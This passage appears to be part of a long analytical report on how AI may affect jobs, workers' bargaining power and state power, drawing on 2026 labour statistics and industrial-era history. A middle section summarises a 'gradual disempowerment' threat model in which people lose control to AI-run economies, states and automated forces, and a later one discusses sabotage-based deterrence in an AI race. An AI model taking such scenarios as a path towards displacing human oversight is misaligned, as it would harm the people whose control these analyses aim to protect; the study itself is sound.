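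The answers about status fit less well. Workers who valued status most said they would give up their jobs for the smallest guaranteed income, typically 60 per cent of their pay, compared with 70 per cent for those who worked mainly for the money. Over half of the workers who valued status most planned to start a business or look for another job, so they may have been counting on finding status elsewhere, which might be difficult if AI could do most paid work.

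This evidence does not show that AI has changed anyone's vote. People who already distrust politicians may also expect the worst of AI. Jacobs acknowledges a similar problem in the survey's results on pay, where gloomier people may both accept less money and expect AI to take their jobs. The survey also relies on people's answers about jobs that might disappear, a weaker measure than that of the European studies, which compared people's actual votes with robots already in factories.

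Some American voters rejected data centres in local ballots in November 2026. Data centres house the computers that AI runs on, but a vote against one does little to protect anyone's job, because an accountant in Ohio is as exposed to an AI system running in Virginia as to one running down the road. Campaigns against data centres have mostly been about electricity bills, water and noise, which depend on where the building stands. The spinners of Suffolk had no machine nearby to break, but some Americans who feared for their jobs may have voted against the nearest part of the AI industry. Researchers could check this by comparing precincts with similar electricity prices and water supplies. If fear for jobs mattered, opposition should have been stronger where more people do office work that AI can already do.

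## Would job loss from AI follow the industrial pattern?

Fear of losing work to AI is so far much more common than losing work to it. In 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge cited a poll in which 40 per cent of Americans feared losing their job to technology, up from 28 per cent two years earlier. In a survey that summer, about 3 per cent of American workers said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. If many more jobs are lost to AI, the political result will depend on the conditions that made earlier losses more or less dangerous: how fast they came, how many people they affected, whether there was other work, and whether those who lost out had an income, could organise and lived in a settled democracy.

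### Jobs in late 2026

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report. But the labour force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, shrank by a million over the year, as Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number in work hardly changed. If the missing million had kept looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6 per cent. Few of them seem to have left because they thought there was no work for them, since only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking for that reason.

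Rainey quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong", saying that most people who want a job have one. But hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. If employers were competing hard for scarce workers, pay should have kept up with prices.

Workers and employers give very different counts of the jobs AI has taken. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI. About 6 per cent had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent linked a promotion to it. Three per cent of the American labour force is about 5 million people. Yet employers have blamed AI for only 214,218 of the job cuts they have announced since 2023, according to a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray &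 Christmas reported in the Chinese news item *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026).

Neither count is reliable. A dismissed worker can only guess at the reason, and public announcements miss most dismissals at small firms. A company may also prefer to blame AI when its real problem is falling sales.

Total announced job cuts have fallen even as employers attribute more of them to AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld 2026) lists 692,510 cuts for the first eleven months of 2026, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of that drop came from government, which had cut unusually heavily the year before. Cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by 160 per cent to 142,393, about a fifth of the total. Technology firms used to dominate this group, but by November insurers and consumer goods makers had begun to cite AI too, according to Challenger, quoted in Inland News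 Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

AI seems to have reduced hiring more than it has caused dismissals. A study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and its partner RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019 (reported in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

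Young workers have lost the most. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents the latest results of a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use records from the payroll company ADP. They find no widespread job loss. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed work. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

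An employment gap of this kind can come from people losing work or from people changing occupation. Suppose 1,000 young people work in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others. If 190 exposed workers lose their jobs and find nothing else, exposed employment falls 19 per cent behind. If 105 exposed workers instead move into the other occupations, 895 remain against 1,105, and the gap is also 19 per cent, but nobody is out of work.

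Unemployment figures help to separate the two cases. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to measure unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August, when new graduates look for their first jobs. The rate was no higher than in earlier summers and had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points, but this wider rate showed no significant rise over earlier summers either. This favours the case in which young people take other jobs, though perhaps worse ones. However, the survey includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise.

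Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and control for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they control for education, and part of it opened before AI was in wide use. It is also larger in their payroll records than in national surveys. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France. Firms there have given fewer permanent contracts to young people in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but they have also ended fewer contracts. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

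### How fast, and how many workers

The loss of hand spinning left about 7.5 per cent of Britain's population needing other work over some sixty years, or roughly 0.13 percentage points a year. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies expect 128 million jobs to be displaced and 217 million created by 2032. The net gain of 89 million is 6 per cent of present employment, which implies a total of about 1.48 billion jobs. The displaced jobs are 8.6 per cent of that total, or 1.7 percentage points a year.

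That rate is about fourteen times the rate for hand spinning, but the two figures count different things. The spinning figure covers job losses in one trade from one cause, as a share of the whole population, including infants. The forecast covers every cause the employers could foresee, including ageing, trade barriers and climate policy, as a share of people in work. CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026) reports that the employers expect AI alone to displace about 18 million jobs and create 19 million. The table also gives the spinning figure as a share of workers, roughly assuming that half of all Britons worked.

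| What disappears | Share | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning, share of population | 7.5% | about 60 years | 0.13 |
| Hand spinning, share of workers | 15% | about 60 years | 0.25 |
| Jobs displaced by AI, employers' forecast | 1.2% | 5 years | 0.24 |
| Jobs displaced by all causes, employers' forecast | 8.6% | 5 years | 1.7 |
| Half of all jobs (invented case) | 50% | 20 years | 2.5 |

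On a like-for-like basis, then, large employers expect AI to displace work about as fast as spinning machines did. People often confuse the total for AI with the total for all causes. Wooldridge, for example, writes that AI might displace 92 million jobs by 2030, but in the Forum's previous report that was the number for all causes combined.

The match is not reassuring, because hand spinning was among the worst cases on record. The match also isn't a forecast of what advanced AI would do. Employers know their own plans, but they are guessing at what AI will be able to do in 2032, and they don't count the jobs their use of AI destroys at competitors.

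If people work for about forty years, roughly one in forty retires each year, so an occupation that stops hiring can lose 2.5 per cent of its jobs a year without dismissing anyone. American white-collar employment has fallen by about 0.6 per cent a year since April 2023, well below that rate. This may be why the change appears in hiring, as it did in Victorian bootmaking. In the invented case, employers could still avoid dismissals, but only if they hired no young people for twenty years.

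AI also affects different workers than industrial robots did. The robots displaced men with little schooling, whereas Brynjolfsson and his colleagues find that women are on average more exposed to AI, and many of the exposed occupations employ graduates. No one knows whether accountants who lose their careers to AI will vote the way displaced machinists did.

### Other work and an income

Displaced people caused less trouble where other employers were growing. Employers outside white-collar work are growing now too, with 4.4 million new jobs. But a farm worker displaced by a threshing machine near Manchester could walk to a factory that would take almost anyone, whereas a paralegal cannot simply become a nurse. In the Forum's report, 44 per cent of the occupations most similar to a declining one are themselves in decline, and about six in ten routes into a growing occupation lead to a quite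 different kind of work. Employers expect the largest job gains in farm work, building and nursing, and they expect 14 in every 100 workers to need training and not get it.

AI could remove this condition in a way that earlier machines could not. A spinning mule could not weave, so cheap yarn meant more work for weavers. If advanced AI can do most paid work, it may also do the new jobs that its lower prices create. Some people have made this argument for a decade, and historical cases cannot settle it because no earlier machine could do so many kinds of work.

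The income floor has improved more since 1830 than any other condition. Sen argued that state benefits kept mass unemployment from causing famine in rich countries, and AI does not weaken that argument as long as governments can pay. The floor is lower in countries such as India and the Philippines, where outsourced office work employs millions and few workers can draw unemployment benefit.

Even in rich countries, the safety net has gaps. American states generally pay unemployment benefit for at most 26 weeks, and in November 28 per cent of the unemployed, 1.9 million people, had been out of work for longer. Benefits also depend on past earnings, so they do little for graduates who have not yet found a job. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) measures AI-related job loss through claims for unemployment benefit, which can be used to detect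 dismissals but not vacancies that employers never advertised.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that jobs should take priority over cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he proposes spending part of the gains from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, so that workers can still choose between employers, as they can in a tight labour market. The history gives him some support, since radical-right parties have done well even in countries with generous benefits. His plan would be much harder to carry out if AI could also do the caring and teaching.

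A slump would be a different danger, and the workers building the new technology might be the first to lose their jobs, as in Bauer's account of Germany. American factories added 13,000 jobs in November and construction firms added 8,000. Rainey credits investment in AI for the factory jobs. Wooldridge puts world spending on AI at up to 2.5 trillion dollars by the end of 2026 and notes that even cash-rich companies are borrowing for it. If that spending stopped suddenly, builders and electricians could lose their jobs before most office workers did. The cause would be falling demand, as in 1929, however useful the AI turned out to be.

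### Organisation and democracy

In the past, workers who could organise usually won concessions, while those who could not either suffered quietly or burned hayricks. A young person who is never hired because of AI has no workplace to organise in and no union to join, and often doesn't know that AI was the reason. The spinners of Suffolk were in a similar position, but people who lose out today can vote and find one another online. Whether workers will keep any bargaining power once AI can replace them is a harder question, and no strike of the industrial age tested it.

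The slump of the 1930s increased the extremist vote most in countries that had not been democracies before 1914. If that pattern holds, the United States, Britain and France are safer than Weimar Germany was, and safer than countries that became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s. The 1930s are evidence that old democracies can survive mass unemployment, but one slump is weaker evidence that they will. Most of them already have larger anti-system parties than they had before industrial robots were introduced. Wooldridge expects AI to change these parties as well as increase their support. He sees American politicians on the left and right, such as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, uniting against AI despite their disagreement about immigration.

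### Arguments from the past

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that history is the only way to study the long-run effects of new technology, because the effects of recent inventions are still unfolding. They criticize books on the future of work for usually including a superficial chapter on the British Industrial Revolution and drawing overly optimistic conclusions from it. They also argue that a historical comparison must match in scale, and that an economist in 1750 could not have foreseen the following century even with perfect data on the recent past. They think the First Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for AI, since it replaced human muscle and dexterity as widely as AI firms now hope to replace human thought.

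Their demand for matching scale is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because the scale of AI's effects is itself in dispute. Their example of 1750 can also be used against them, because if AI is a bigger change than steam, a historian who knows everything about steam is in the same position as the economist in that example.

Optimists about AI judge earlier technology by its effects over centuries. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that technology has made lives better and that this history is a helpful guide to AI. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, treats AI as the latest in a series of waves in which new industries replace old ones, and expects long-run prosperity after difficulties in the short and medium run. The optimists are right about the past two centuries as a whole, but a woman who lost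 her spinning work in 1785 died before wages caught up with output. Wages eventually rose partly because machines still needed people to run them. Zeytoon-Nejad accepts that AI differs here, since it can take over the thinking that earlier machines left to humans.

Pessimists answer that the arrival of farming left most people worse off for about ten thousand years, and the arrival of industry did so for about a century. People alive during a transition have little reason to care about the average over all time. Vaccines and sanitation don't fit this pattern, because they helped people almost at once. Defenders of the argument reply that the harm comes from technologies that change production and strengthen those who are already powerful.

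The pessimists' claim about industry is too strong, since average real wages in Britain rose even while spinners' and weavers' families became poorer. How much these groups suffered also depended on choices Britain could have made differently, such as taxing imported grain and denying workers the vote.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and think that society's resilience is the most neglected defence. The employment figures for 2026 fit their argument about pace, since AI has advanced quickly and total employment has hardly moved. But the figures would look the same if firms were only at the start of a rapid change.

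Wooldridge thinks speed sets AI apart. Four decades passed between Edison's demonstration of electric light in 1879 and its arrival in many ordinary American homes, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within months. But electricity needed wires in every street, while ChatGPT reached people through phones they already owned. Jobs depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work, which is slower than the spread of either technology. The greater difficulty for Kapoor and his colleagues is that firms and governments, though both institutions, need not change at the same speed. Cotton factories took about twenty years to destroy hand spinning of cotton. Parliament took another thirty years to widen the vote, and then made poor relief harsher.

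Wooldridge makes the darkest forecast. He argues that economic revolutions breed resentment because they disrupt settled ways of doing things, make a few people extremely rich and leave others feeling that they have lost control of their lives. He warns that, unless governments handle the change well, it will produce rebellions on a scale never seen before. He describes two incidents from April 2026. In San Francisco, police allegedly found a man carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives' names and addresses. In Indianapolis, someone fired thirteen shots into the home of a councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Both incidents are serious, but neither is clearly about lost work. By comparison, the Swing riots involved some 3,000 incidents in a country with a twentieth of America's present population.

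Violence is possible even when few jobs have been lost, because people also act on what they expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasters who imagine society sliding into disaster without anyone resisting. He argues that the worst disruption may come before advanced AI arrives, from the expectation of it. The Lancashire weavers who attacked power looms in 1812 fit his argument, since there were still too few looms to have done them much harm. Expectations can also change the labour market directly. If students avoid accountancy because they expect AI to take it over, the profession will shrink even if the software turns out to be poor. Such choices may explain some of the missing young workers in the Stanford data.

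### Choosing what to compare AI with

Any estimate of how likely an outcome is depends on which earlier cases one counts as similar, a difficulty statisticians call the reference-class problem. There is often no neutral way to choose those cases.

People who warn of upheaval tend to start from the Luddites, 1917 and 1933, which are well known because they ended badly. Suppose that twenty new machines each displaced many workers, and that violent unrest followed four of them. Someone who studies only those four will find a new machine behind every case of unrest and may conclude that machines lead to violence, though unrest followed only one machine in five. Telephone switching, tractors and bootmaking machines displaced hundreds of thousands or even millions of people with little lasting political trouble, and few people outside economic history have heard of those episodes. Optimists are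 also selective when they count only the gains that survived into the present.

Even if historical cases were chosen without bias, we would still have to decide which ones are comparable to AI. If AI is comparable to labour-saving machines in general, there are dozens of cases, and most passed without revolution. If it is comparable only to changes as large as the first Industrial Revolution, there are one or two, and a long and uneven period of hardship followed them. If it is comparable only to machines that can do nearly all human work, there are none. Schneider and Vipond argue for comparing AI with the large changes, while Zeytoon-Nejad's series of waves implies the broader comparison with labour-saving machines.

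With so little to count, the choice of list does most of the work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of violent upheaval is 10 per cent if AI resembles earlier machines and 50 per cent if it does not. Someone who is nine tenths sure of the resemblance gets

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 per cent,

and someone who is nine tenths sure of the opposite gets 46 per cent. They could agree about every fact of the nineteenth century and still disagree this much. Jedlička accordingly uses historical analogies only to suggest what might happen, without assuming that AI will repeat any precedent.

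Studying the conditions one at a time avoids some of the trouble. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, but researchers can compare thousands of English parishes and hundreds of German districts to estimate how much nearby jobs or deep spending cuts changed what people did. Those estimates apply to AI only if people still respond in the same way. They also can't show the effect of changing a condition that never varied in the past, such as the economy's need for human workers somewhere, which held for every parish and district.

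What happens to the jobs that displaced people move into could settle part of the dispute. The employers in the Forum's survey expect nursing and building to be among the largest sources of new jobs up to 2032. If clerks who move into such work are still doing it ten years later, AI's effect on jobs will look more like steam's. If machines take over that work too within a few years, the nineteenth century will be a poor guide.

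## AI and the power of workers and states

If machines keep taking the jobs that displaced workers move into, workers will lose their bargaining power along with their wages. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to depart from the pattern of industrialisation. Industrial workers won the vote, social insurance and shorter hours when employers needed their labour, governments needed their taxes and generals needed them as soldiers. If AI can do the work, generate taxable profits and fight wars, workers will have much less to withhold.

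The argument depends on the claim that the powerful made concessions in the past because they needed the people below them. Armies provide the best test, because states' need for soldiers grew enormously and then shrank.

### Soldiers, votes and taxes

Before railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measures the forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The average wartime army grew from 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 482,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. Allowing for lasting differences between countries, the paper finds that armies were about 2 million larger after 1859, when France first made heavy use of railways in a war. They were about 1.2 million smaller after 1970, when cruise missiles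 began to let states hit distant targets precisely.

The two world wars account for most of the rise, and great powers have fought few wars since 1970, so the timing is only rough evidence. Track length is a more direct measure, and each extra thousand kilometres of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that states preparing for war usually nationalised their railways and did not extend them any faster, which makes it less likely that war preparation explains the link.

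Mass armies needed the middle classes too. Through most of the nineteenth century, rich men could generally buy a substitute or an exemption from conscription. Austria made service universal in 1868 and Russia in 1874, and France did so for good in 1905.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested whether states gave men the vote in return for military service. They studied 1,371 country-years in which some men still could not vote, and found 47 extensions of the suffrage to poorer men. Without conscription, a country had about a 1.5 per cent chance of an extension in a given year, in peace or war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. The last figure is imprecise because there were only 47 extensions to study.

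Conscription had no such link with votes for women, whom states rarely drafted. Nor did it make a full transition to democracy more likely, even just after a war, when armed men were coming home and a revolt was most dangerous. Ingesson and colleagues conclude that states extended the vote to reward service, not in response to the threat of revolution. In Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, set out in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, states do this because conscripts fight hard only if they have something to gain from winning, and the vote gives them a lasting share of the gains.

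Soldiers also seem to have won higher taxes on the rich. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage examined two centuries of inheritance taxes and found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised them, but little evidence that wider suffrage did. They had argued in *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010) that states that conscripted poor men faced demands to tax the rich more heavily. Juliana Londoño Vélez found a similar effect on income tax after wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served, according to her abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

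Governments may have taxed the rich simply because wars are expensive and the rich had the money, though Tchaouchev (2025) argues in *The Costs of War* that comparisons between countries cannot isolate why they did so. But Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent the increase.

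Taxes and voting rights fared differently after the mass army ended. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, support for progressive taxes weakened as memories of the world wars faded. But the United States, which lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971 while drafting men of that age for Vietnam, kept it there after ending the draft two years later. This suggests that concessions written into a constitution outlast the need that produced them, at least for fifty years. However, governments still needed workers and taxpayers during those years, so people had lost only their leverage as soldiers.

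People's power also depends on whether they can withhold what others need from them. Plantation owners relied entirely on slaves, who had no rights, and Stalin's government needed the labour of the peasants it starved.

### Living on oil

Oil-rich countries are a rough example of states that can do without their people's work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives mainly on payments for a resource rather than on taxing its citizens. Such countries tend to have slower growth, more poverty and less accountable governments than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

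Researchers disagree about the statistical evidence that oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 Michael Ross compared countries and found that those relying on oil were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that oil exporters might have been autocratic for reasons that predated oil. They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of a windfall depends on who collects it.

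Two oil states can also treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over 8,000 dollars a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend money on welfare to prevent revolt when the threat is credible, as it was in Oman.

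Norway is the exception usually cited. Its oil fund is worth more than 300,000 dollars for each citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

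### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI would put every state and large company in the position of an oil exporter. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI and robots do most work better and more cheaply than people, so employers stop hiring and wages collapse.
2. Companies earn their income from AI, and governments earn theirs from taxing those companies.
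3. Schools, hospitals and benefits no longer pay for themselves through a more productive workforce, so governments lose a reason to provide them.
4. People without income or useful skills cannot pressure anyone to change this.

They think the curse would be worse than the one that comes with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI would keep improving and could replace both.

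Tax revenue provides a way to check whether this is happening. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and Drago and Laine say that a shift towards such figures would be a sign of the curse. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have calculated how far taxes on work could fall. If *α* is the share of national income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when its tax rate rises, the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of national income, is

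(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

If *ε* is 0.5, the limit falls from 46 per cent when capital receives 40 per cent of income to under 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose replacing the lost revenue with a tax on the use of AI, for example 10 per cent on top of what customers pay for its output. Each country would tax the AI used within its borders, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. The tax could keep schools and pensions funded, but it would not restore people's leverage, because the government would still not need their work. Irwin, Wu and Barez accept the comparison with oil states and want governments to pass such taxes while they still have a reason to. However, they overstate the comparison when they write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

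### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond money. They say that people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human workers, audiences, officials and soldiers. They consider this dependence on people more important than the deliberate acts, and easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

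In this account, people could lose power without anyone seizing it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Firms that let AI make decisions outcompete firms that wait for human approval, and governments adopt AI to keep up with rivals. Officials begin to rely on it to draft and interpret laws. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917, but an automated force might not. Elections could continue but have less and less influence on what governments do.

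Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one system may fail to correct another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with a basic income. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens who once funded the government now depend on it. Companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which brings them more profit. At first, people might live well but lose influence. Later, in the worst case, AI would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

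Rising wages in the early years would not disprove this. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. In industrial Britain, by contrast, pay first lagged behind output and then caught up.

### Votes, customers and resistance

People would keep the right to vote even if no one would pay much for their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else, partly because pensioners vote. Workers also support pensions because they expect to grow old and have elderly parents, so pensioners are an imperfect comparison for people whose work is no longer needed. Still, pensions show that a government can keep paying people who no longer do paid work.

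Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can break the curse, citing Norway. They doubt that many countries could follow it, since few are as democratic or as free of corruption. This concern applies less to the countries where most AI companies are based, although the United States is a much more unequal democracy than Norway was when it found oil. Drago and Laine also argue that a state that taxed AI to pay for a basic income would fall behind its rivals. This is far from certain, since the Nordic countries have kept high taxes for decades without becoming poor. However, those countries have never had to tax an industry on which their military security depended.

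Companies' need for customers gives their owners a reason to support a basic income but does not guarantee one, contrary to the common argument that companies could not let most people become poor. A firm that replaces 1,000 workers saves all their wages and loses only the few things those workers bought from it. If every firm does the same, they all lose customers, but none could have prevented this by keeping its own staff. Drago and Laine add that the economy could adapt to the loss, with owners selling energy, land, chips and robots to one another and to governments.

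Jedlička objects that Kulveit and his co-authors include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas he expects people to resist. He foresees conflict between those who lose from AI and those whose jobs and fortunes depend on it, with different outcomes in the European Union, the United States and China, whose laws and labour protections differ. He also points out that many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than workers harmed by earlier machines. In 2023, for instance, Hollywood's writers went on strike and won limits on the studios' use of AI.

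The writers' success also supports the argument he criticises, because the studios still needed them. Swedish factory workers could strike for higher pay when electricity made them scarce, while farm workers whom motors could replace gained nothing from striking. If workers' leverage comes from being needed, resistance is likely to work best early, before AI can do the strikers' jobs.

### Less revolution and less reform

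People who fear that AI will cause upheaval and people who fear that it will leave workers powerless make opposite predictions about what workers will be able to do. If Drago and Laine are right, there might be no repeat of the Russian Revolution of 1917, because a revolt would fail. But according to the theory that elites share power to avoid revolution, the fear of revolt also helped to bring about reform. Drago and Laine cite the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. AI could make total war and revolution less likely to help the poor.

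Even a modest fall in a revolt's chance of success might free the rich from having to make concessions, as the earlier invented country shows. Each poor person there earned £10 a year and could expect £11 from a successful revolt, so the rich had to offer something. If surveillance and armed drones cut the chance of success to four in five, and failed rebels got nothing, a revolt would be worth only £8.80 on average. That is less than the £10 the poor already earn, so they would not revolt, and the rich would no longer need to concede anything.

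Now suppose that AI also halves the poor's income to £5 and gives the difference to the rich. Revolt, worth £8.80, becomes attractive again. The rich could rule without concessions only if its chance of success fell below 5 ÷ 11, or about 45 per cent. AI would therefore make revolt more attractive by lowering wages and less attractive by making it less likely to succeed. The dangerous period would come if wages fell before governments could prevent a revolt, and that would also be the best time to win reforms. The evidence about conscription suggests, however, that elites sometimes gave people the vote because they needed their help, not because they feared them. Where that was the motive, elites who no longer needed people's help would have less reason to grant reforms, whether or not people could still revolt.

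### A fast lead in AI

During the world wars, competition between states made ordinary people more valuable to their governments. A war fought by machines would not have this effect, but rivalry over AI could still cause one. Some people expect AI to shift power within months, whereas railways and steel took decades.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research itself, so that progress speeds up and the leader pulls further ahead. If AI capability doubles every year, a country with a six-month lead has systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. The leader could then develop weapons or cyberattacks that disable its rivals' defences, perhaps including their nuclear forces.

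A rival that expected this would have the motive for preventive war. In the earlier two-round example, war destroyed a quarter of the prize, and a state with a 0.8 chance of winning now kept the peace even though its chance was going to fall to 0.4. If its chance were going to fall to zero instead, peace would be worth at most 1 to it and fighting would still be worth 1.2, so it would fight.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that once an American victory is clear, the United States should offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. Such a promise does not solve the commitment problem, because China would have to trust it when nothing could make the United States keep it.

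War between nuclear powers would destroy far more than a quarter of the prize, though. With these odds, fighting stops being worthwhile once a war destroys more than 37.5 per cent. A state that feared falling behind would therefore look for a less destructive option than war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage. They expect any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence to face spying, cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres, and each side would hold back because it knows this. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

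Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, replied that the nuclear parallel is weak. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but governments may not see a rival's AI progress in time or agree on how much of it justifies sabotage. They also can't be sure that sabotage would set the rival back for long. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 did not start a wider war, but Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret. A strike on a data centre in the United States or China would be much more likely to escalate.

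States might instead limit the source of the new power, as the naval powers did with battleships in 1922. Inspectors could count data centres and advanced chips fairly easily, but better algorithms would be easy to hide.

The closest precedent for a sudden lead is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but the government did not attack. The monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs in those years, so a larger lead might have given it more leverage. The American lead in nuclear weapons also did not last. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, notes that the dominance doctrine assumes a leader could keep or widen its advantage indefinitely.

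### Inventing and spreading a technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country is more likely to become the most powerful by spreading a technology with many uses widely through its economy than by inventing it first.

Germany is his most telling case. Around 1900 it led the world in chemicals and was strong in electrical equipment, the most advanced industries of the time, yet the United States became the leading economic power. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. Britain had spread iron machinery in a similar way during the first Industrial Revolution, relying on its many skilled mechanics. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry,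 and many Americans expected it to overtake them, but the United States spread computers more widely through its economy and stayed ahead.

If AI follows this pattern, a country that builds the best system a year before its rivals will gain only a modest advantage. Its power will grow over decades as hospitals, factories and ministries learn to use AI, and its rivals will have time to copy it. Such a slow shift in power would give a declining state much less reason to attack.

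Ding's cases are about economic growth, but a military advantage may not require a technology to spread as widely. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities in 1945 with atomic bombs, when nuclear technology had hardly affected its economy. An AI system that could disable an enemy's communications would be useful in war even if hospitals had not yet adopted AI. Ding's argument is therefore better evidence against a rapid shift in wealth than against a sudden shift in military power.

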